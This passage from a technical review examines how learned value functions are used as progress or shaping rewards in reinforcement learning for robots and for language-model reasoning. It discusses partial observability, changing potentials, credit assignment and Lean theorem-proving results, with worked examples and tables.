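These agents earned a reward at each step based on how high the value estimate was, not how much it had changed, so the findings only partly apply to progress rewards. If push-back lowered all of an agent's estimates by the same factor, a progress reward would shrink by that factor but keep its sign. Uneven push-back is more dangerous because it can make the reward for entering a frequently visited state negative when it would otherwise be positive.

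For tests on a real robot arm, Ayalew and colleagues trained the network on videos of people in kitchens and didn't use push-back. Instead, they replaced some current images with frames from unrelated videos and labelled them −1. The robot learned each task by imitating 20 successful and 20 failed demonstrations, giving more weight to actions from states the network scored highly. It did better on all four tasks with this network's scores than with those of two other visual reward models. In failed attempts to open a drawer, the scores began to fall behind those of successful attempts at about the point where the robot went off course.

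### What images don't show

More training on failures doesn't help if the failure isn't visible in the camera image. If the gripper blocks the view of the cup it is supposed to be holding, a held cup and a dropped cup produce the same image and get the same value estimate. Krack and colleagues conclude that the invariance guarantee doesn't apply to their model. The theorem requires a potential that is a function of the state, and an image shows only part of the state.

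The consequences depend on what else the agent can see. Even without a complete view, the shaping rewards still cancel as long as the model gives an image the same value when the robot arrives and when it leaves. In Krack and colleagues' experiments, the policy received the exact positions of the objects, and the simulator decided whether the task was done. A hidden drop could slow learning there, but it shouldn't change which policy is best.

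With that set-up, agents trained on the success signal alone learned some of the eight tasks, such as closing a window. Agents learned most of the others only with a dense reward, either the simulator's own or the success signal plus shaping from the learned model. No agent learned the assembly task.

A robot that has only the images is worse off, because the theorem compares the actions available in a state, and two states can share an image. "Cup held" and "cup dropped" call for different actions, so there may be no single best action for the image they share. The problem is more serious if the reward model also decides when the task is finished, as it does in Tan and colleagues' work, because a failure that the images don't show can then earn the full task reward.

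One remedy is to give the model memory by letting it see the whole attempt. Krack and colleagues point out that it can then base its potential on what the robot has reason to believe about the hidden part of the state, and that earlier theoretical work recovered the guarantee for such potentials.

### Failed states below zero

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines memory with training on failures. Its reward model can take earlier frames of the current attempt as input, along with the images it is comparing. Xu, Jin and colleagues created the failure examples by altering successful recordings with an image editor. Some edits remove the object from the gripper, put the wrong object there, replace the target or leave the robot holding something it should have released.

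If a successful frame has progress g, the failed version gets a potential of −g. A robot that loses its object 60% of the way through a task therefore goes from 0.60 to −0.60, for a progress reward of −1.20. If it recovers completely, it receives a reward of +1.20. Other edits hide part of the scene behind a hand, alter the background or add irrelevant objects. These versions keep the original g, which teaches the model to ignore such changes.

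Xu and colleagues describe −g as a designed label, not a probability of failure. The label makes late failures look worse than early ones, even when they are equally easy to repair. An empty gripper gets −0.10 early in a task and −0.90 near the end, though picking the object up again may take the same effort. As with other labels based on elapsed time, the sign is more meaningful than the size.

The table shows the effect of the two additions. In simulation, Xu and colleagues measured average success on three tasks. On the real robot, they counted successful insertions over 20 trials, each of which consisted of inserting the same block four times.

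| Reward | Simulated success (%) | Real insertions (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, longer training | 85.8 | 48 |
| With progress model, neither addition | 72.2 | 46 |
| With progress model and history | 75.1 | 67 |
| With progress model and failure training | 80.6 | 50 |
| With progress model and both | 86.8 | 71 |

Failure training helped more in simulation, and history helped more on the real robot. The benefit of history fits the real task, where the same view of the block above its pegs recurs four times in each trial. A model without history can't tell the second insertion from the fourth. With both additions, the robot completed all four insertions in 15 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for the task reward alone.

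On the real robot, a progress model with neither addition did no better than the task reward, but it had only 200 practice episodes, compared with 300 for the task reward. The training gap was larger in simulation (300 rounds versus 1,000), so the model's lower score there doesn't show that it was harmful. Xu and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences, such as 67 versus 71 insertions, mean little.

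The simulated results are also hard to reconcile with the invariance theorem. The policies learned with γ = 1 and GRPO, which normally gives every step in an attempt the same score based on the total reward. If every attempt starts and ends with a potential of 0, as the theorem requires, the shaping rewards add up to 0 and the progress model has no effect. The differences in the table suggest either that some attempts ended with a potential other than 0 or that the algorithm scored parts of an attempt separately. In the first case, a negative final potential would directly penalize failure, which may be useful, but the shaping would no longer be neutral.

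Rank correlation reflected little of the improvement from adding history. In Xu and colleagues' tests, history raised the average rank correlation from 0.967 to 0.986, while on the real robot it raised the number of insertions from 50 to 71 for models with failure training.

### When the value function changes during training

A reward model that keeps learning creates another source of error, because a state's potential can change between the robot's arrival and its departure. Suppose the robot receives 0.60 for reaching a state, the network updates, and the robot then loses only 0.50 on leaving, so it keeps 0.10 without having made progress. Subtracting the original 0.60 instead would make the gain and the loss cancel again.

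According to Adamczyk and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved that an agent trained with reward shaping can still converge to the optimal policy when the potential changes at every time step and never converges. The 2012 study mainly used randomly generated potentials and didn't show faster learning.

Adamczyk and colleagues looked for a changing potential that would help training. Their method, bootstrapped reward shaping, uses the agent's current value estimate, multiplied by a scale η, as the potential, so it needs no demonstrations or separate reward model. The potential stays fixed between training updates and changes with the estimate at each update.

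This creates a feedback loop. The agent uses the estimate to calculate its reward, then uses the reward to correct the estimate. Substituting the potential into the temporal-difference error gives

δ = r + (1 + η)[γV(s′) − V(s)].

With η = 2, the agent's predictions count three times as much, relative to the real reward r, as they would without shaping.

If the agent overrates a state by 0.10 and γ = 0.99, ordinary learning sets the target for the preceding state 0.099 too high. With η = 2, that target is 0.297 too high, and if the agent adopts it in full, the target for the state before that is 0.88 too high. An error in the current state's estimate moves that state's own target in the opposite direction. If every other estimate is exact and the agent replaces its estimate completely at each update, an error of +0.10 becomes −0.20, then +0.40, doubling and changing sign each time.

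An equal error in every state is much less harmful because the two effects nearly cancel. An error of 0.10 shrinks to 0.097 at the next update. As with a fixed model, the harm comes from errors that differ between states.

To prove convergence, Adamczyk and colleagues require every update to shrink the largest possible error. Each update can multiply that error by up to |η| + γ|1 + η|, so this number has to be below 1. For positive η, the condition is

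η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ),

which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.99. Within this limit, the learned values settle at the true optimal values divided by 1 + η, and the best action in each state stays the same.

Adamczyk and colleagues tested scales from 0.5 to 10 on 40 Atari games, with five runs per setting and 10 million steps of training. A scale of about η = 2 gave the best overall results, although it is roughly 400 times the largest value that the proof covers. The worst-case multiplier at η = 2 is 4.97, so the proof gives no guarantee there.

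This is consistent with the theorem, because the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The condition assumes that the agent replaces each estimate completely, whereas real algorithms usually move it a small part of the way toward the new value. In a simple case with one available action per state, a learning rate of 0.1 and η = 2, the updates are the same as ordinary learning with a rate of 0.3 and rewards a third as large, which can be stable. As with provers, some of the speed-up may therefore come from a higher effective learning rate.

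Another reason the reported gains for individual games are probably too high is that Adamczyk and colleagues picked the best of six non-zero scales for each game and compared it with no shaping. Even if shaping had no effect, the best of six equally noisy averages would on average be about 1.3 standard errors above the true mean. The overall result for a single scale of 2 is less affected, but the same games were used to identify 2 as the best scale. A designer with a new task would have to choose the scale before seeing the results, and the task reward would be the only outside information to correct a bad value estimate.

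## Whether a change in value shows which step deserves credit

Even with an exact value function, a single step can get a misleading score, because a rise in value may be due to luck. Suppose a robot with a 0.50 chance of finishing its task pushes a plate hard towards a rack. The push is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0.90 or one worth 0.10, so the robot's progress is either +0.40 or −0.40. The push's action value is the average of the two state values, 0.50, so its advantage is 0 and it deserves neither credit nor blame.

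Averaging removes the luck, but it takes many attempts. Suppose the robot could also use a gentle push, which it rarely tries and which always leads to a state worth 0.60. On any one attempt, the hard push has an even chance of scoring higher than the gentle push. The robot needs about 45 hard pushes for a 95% chance that their average score is below the gentle push's score.

Policy-gradient training averages over many attempts, but a filter that selects individual steps doesn't. On one task, Hu and colleagues kept the 30% of action sequences with the largest gains in value at each stage. Suppose a robot uses a hard push and a gentle push equally often, from a starting value of 0.55. A gentle push would always gain 0.05. A hard push would gain 0.35 half the time and lose 0.45 the other half, so it is worse on average. The top 30% would still contain every successful hard push (25% of attempts)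 and only a few gentle ones, so five-sixths of the training data would show the worse action.

### When the change equals the advantage

The plain change in value equals the advantage if the action fully determines the next state, the step earns no reward of its own, and future rewards are not discounted.

A reward given partway through a task can make a good step look bad. If a robot is certain to earn a reward of 0.20 for placing its first cup, the value of its state includes that 0.20 until the robot places the cup. The value then drops by 0.20, even though placing the cup was the right step.

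A language model writing out a solution meets all three conditions if the only reward is for the final answer. But a model that searches the web doesn't control what the search returns, so the change in value across a search depends partly on luck, as it does for the hard push. Only the average change over many searches measures how much the decision to search helped.

### Blame that arrives late

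An exact value function falls as soon as a language model writes a line containing an error. A learned value function may not fall until a later line exposes the error. One-step credit then penalizes the line that exposed the error instead of the line that introduced it.

In a hypothetical example, a model is in a state with a value of 0.75. It has a 75% chance of writing a sound line. If it does, it never checks the line and succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise, it writes a faulty line. It then has a 50% chance of checking its work and finding the error, in which case it succeeds 60% of the time. If it doesn't check, it always fails. The exact value after a faulty line is therefore 0.30.

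Now suppose a value network can't distinguish the sound line from the faulty one and gives 0.75 after either. This is the correct average, since 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75. The network also correctly gives 0.60 after a check. If the model continues without checking, the network gives 0.77, because most unchecked lines are sound.

| Step | Progress with exact values | Progress with the network |
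|---|---|---|
| Writing the faulty line | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Checking it and finding the error | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Carrying on without a check | −0.30 | +0.02 |

The network's value estimates are right on average for every situation it can distinguish, but changes in those estimates penalize the check and reward carrying on. This model checks only when something is wrong, so a check is a sign that the solution has a problem.

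An outcome reward counteracts the effect, since after a faulty line the model succeeds 60% of the time if it checks and never if it carries on. If training adds the network's progress to this reward with a weight of α, checking scores 0.60 − 0.15α and carrying on scores 0.02α, so checking scores higher only if α is below about 3.5. Setlur and colleagues used weights of 5 and 3, though they applied them to a prover's progress. If each step instead gets credit for all later changes in value, and a trusted check sets the final value, the network's error cancels and checking still scores higher.

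### RUDDER and the origin of the idea

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of replacing a delayed reward with changes in a learned prediction of it. The method trains a recurrent network, which reads an episode step by step and keeps a memory of it, to predict the episode's final return at every step. The reward for each step is the change in that prediction. A correction at the end of the episode makes up for any remaining prediction error, so the rewards still add up to the true return and the best policies stay the same.

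In their theory, the ideal reward for an action is its action value minus the action value of the previous action. This scores the hard push correctly. If the action before it also had an action value of 0.50, the push gets 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. The luck affects the reward for the next action instead. In the good state, an action with a value of 0.90 gets +0.40 and one with a value of 0.80 gets +0.30. Both rewards include the same gain from luck, so it doesn't affect which action scores higher. For text, this difference equals ordinary progress, because Q(s, a) equals V(s′).

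Credit can also arrive late, a problem Arjona-Medina and colleagues call "explaining away". If the final image shows an open door, a network can predict success from that image alone, and picking up the key many steps earlier gets no credit. They address this by feeding the network the differences between successive states. The key then shows up as a change only at the step when the agent picks it up, so the network has to store the event at that step.

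In one test, an agent made 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affected its return. The best opening lost 50 points immediately and gained 150 at the end, while any other opening gained 50 immediately. RUDDER learned the best opening much faster than potential-based shaping did, even though the shaping potentials came from RUDDER's redistributed rewards. Shaping leaves the delayed reward at the end, so the agent still has to link it to the opening across 18 random moves.

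The results on 52 Atari games were weaker. RUDDER had a higher average score than its PPO baseline on 29 games and a lower one on 23, which could easily be chance. It did considerably better on four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards. They warn that redistribution can also introduce spurious rewards, because the prediction may change when the true expected return hasn't. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) still uses the method, with a network of just 16 hidden units.

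### VinePPO: replacing the value network with fresh completions

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured how well a value network trained alongside a language model ranks possible next steps. They ran 256 completions from each step to get nearly exact values. They then sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the network did little better for most of training.

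The network's estimates were often imprecise. The share within 0.05 of the true value started low and gradually rose to 65%. Errors were larger towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this is because early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied.

However, the network looked well trained by a standard measure, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. Both findings can be true if value varies mostly between easy and hard problems. Suppose values have a standard deviation of 0.35 across problems but only 0.05 across the next steps from a given state. A network that predicts only each problem's difficulty would explain 98% of the variance in value but rank next steps no better than chance. A progress signal is the change in value between steps of the same problem, so the difficulty that this network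 predicts correctly cancels out.

VinePPO replaces the network with nine fresh completions from the start and end of each reasoning step. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) also describes the step's advantage as the average reward of the completions after it minus the average before it. This solves the problem of late blame. In the example above, only 30% of completions from the faulty line would succeed, so the line itself would get the blame, even if no network could detect the error.

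These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, and they picked the best of the five next steps far more reliably. RhoMath 1.1B reached PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates, and DeepSeekMath 7B in 2.8 times fewer, though both models are now dated. Each update took up to 5 times longer for RhoMath and twice as long for DeepSeekMath, so they reached that accuracy only 3.0 and 1.5 times faster.

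### Training on every prefix

Sampling fresh completions takes a lot of compute, so methods such as PRIME train a network on final outcomes instead. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a network can judge whole solutions well and still credit the wrong steps. The network's token scores have to add up to a good prediction of the outcome, but this barely restricts how the total is divided among the tokens.

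Suppose a failed solution with three steps should have a total score of −2. The step scores could be 0, −2 and 0, but they could also be −2, 0 and 0, or +1, +1 and −4. If the error is in the second step, only the first set gives that step a negative score, but the training loss is the same for all three. The network may therefore base its step scores on formatting or anything else that tends to accompany success.

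IPVRM trains the score of every prefix, meaning the solution up to a given token, to predict the final outcome, so it needs no labels beyond those outcomes. A sound prefix gets a label of 0 whenever the rest of the solution goes wrong, but its labels still average 0.90 if 90% of the solutions that begin with it succeed. If only 30% succeed after a faulty line, the average drops to 0.30 at that line.

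Gao, Chen and colleagues tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a solution. The table shows average F1 scores out of 100. Implicit PRM is the method trained only on whole solutions, and Q-RM is an explicit reward model.

| Base model | Implicit PRM | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
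| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The advantage over Implicit PRM is much smaller for picking the best of several finished solutions. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods averaged 46.8% and 46.7% on that task, so judging whole solutions well is little evidence of crediting steps well. For the ProcessBench scores, Gao, Chen and colleagues rated each step by how much it changed the running total. For all the implicit models, these ratings found errors better than the running total did.

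Giving more weight to early prefixes in training also helped the model find errors. With Qwen3-0.6B, the ProcessBench average was 40.1 with more weight on early prefixes and 37.2 with more weight on late ones. Giving more weight to late prefixes worked better for choosing among finished solutions.

The paper's introduction describes the signal as a change in the predicted probability of success, but the method section describes it as "neither a probability difference" nor an unbiased estimate of the return. One reason is that training uses the running total divided by the number of tokens, while the reward uses the change in the undivided total. Suppose the total is 10 after ten tokens, which gives an average of 1 and a success score of 0.731. If the next token adds 0.5, the average falls to 0.955 and the success score to 0.722. The raw signal for that token is positive even though the model's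 success score fell.

The signal still improved training. With Qwen3-0.6B, outcome rewards alone gave an average accuracy of 14.5% on five sets of mathematics problems. Adding step scores from Implicit PRM lowered this to 13.3%, while adding IPVRM's scores raised it to 16.3%. With Llama-3.2-1B, the corresponding figures were 4.2%, 4.5% and 4.7%, which are too close to show much.

### When a checker finds the first error

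In formal mathematics, a program can locate errors exactly. A proof in the language Lean is a series of commands called tactics, and Lean's checker reports which ones fail. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) used these reports to train language models that write a whole proof in one go. These models can't go back and repair a tactic, so one failed tactic invalidates the whole proof.

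An exact value function would rise with every valid tactic and fall to 0 at the first error. Suppose a proof needs three more tactics, and each has an 80% chance of being valid if the previous ones were. The value starts at 0.8³ = 0.51 and would rise to 0.64, 0.80 and 1.00 if all three were valid. If the second tactic fails, the value drops from 0.64 to 0 and stays there. Progress is then +0.13 for the first tactic, −0.64 for the second and 0 for the third.

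Kim and Yun use fixed scores instead of estimating this value. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones score −0.10. They subtract the model's success rate on the problem from each score, then add the result to the usual outcome signal.

They describe the scores as a rough version of potential-based shaping but don't claim to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The invariance theorem doesn't apply because the same tactic in the same state can score 1 or −0.05, depending on how the proof ends, whereas the change in a potential would be the same both times.

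The table shows the percentage of problems that the STP-Lean model solved within 32 or 64 attempts on two sets of theorems. In the third row, every tactic in a failed proof scores −0.10, wherever the error is.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
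| Outcome and tactic scores, equal penalties | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Outcome and tactic scores, smaller penalty before the error | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

Penalizing every tactic equally gives no information about where the error is, but on MiniF2F it kept most of the improvement over the outcome reward. With 32 attempts, it did better than the scores that locate the error. Much of the benefit may therefore come from repeating the outcome signal at every tactic. On ProofNet, though, locating the error helped by about one percentage point.

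Kim and Yun also document a case of late blame. On a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the given equation. It then called a tactic that handles only linear arithmetic with whole numbers. The tactic couldn't prove the goal and got the larger penalty. The nine substitutions had brought the proof no closer to completion, but they got only the small penalty because they were valid.

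The chance of success had probably dropped when the model chose this approach, well before the first error. Lean's checker can't detect that drop because it tests whether each tactic is valid, not whether it is useful. Sampling new completions from earlier points in the proof could reveal the drop, and Lean could check each one without a learned model. The same method would work for programs with reliable tests, where a failure may also appear long after the decision that caused it.

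### How long a step should be

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards for whole answers, steps and single tokens. A single token rarely affects the outcome enough to measure. Gao, Chen and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens at each point and completed the solution once from each token. The change in their model's running total had a correlation of only 0.02 with whether the completion succeeded.

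They expected only a weak correlation between a token's change in value and the final outcome, because one token seldom decides a long solution. Even with exact values, the correlation would be little higher. If a token typically changes the chance of success by 0.02 and the overall success rate is near 50%, the correlation with a single outcome can't be much above 0.04.

Longer steps are easier to measure and reduce the risk of blaming a later step for an earlier error. If a single step includes both the faulty line and the check in the earlier example, the network's value falls from 0.75 to 0.60 over that step. The resulting score of −0.15 is the same as the score from the true values. But that score discourages the check along with the error.

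Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps barely changed the chance of success, so splitting steps into smaller pieces mainly adds scores near zero. In Lean, a tactic is a natural unit because its first word usually determines the approach. Kim and Yun got the best results by giving the tactic's score only to its first token. On MiniF2F with 64 attempts, the model solved 59.2% of problems this way, compared with 57.8% when every token received the score and 57.5% when only the last one did.
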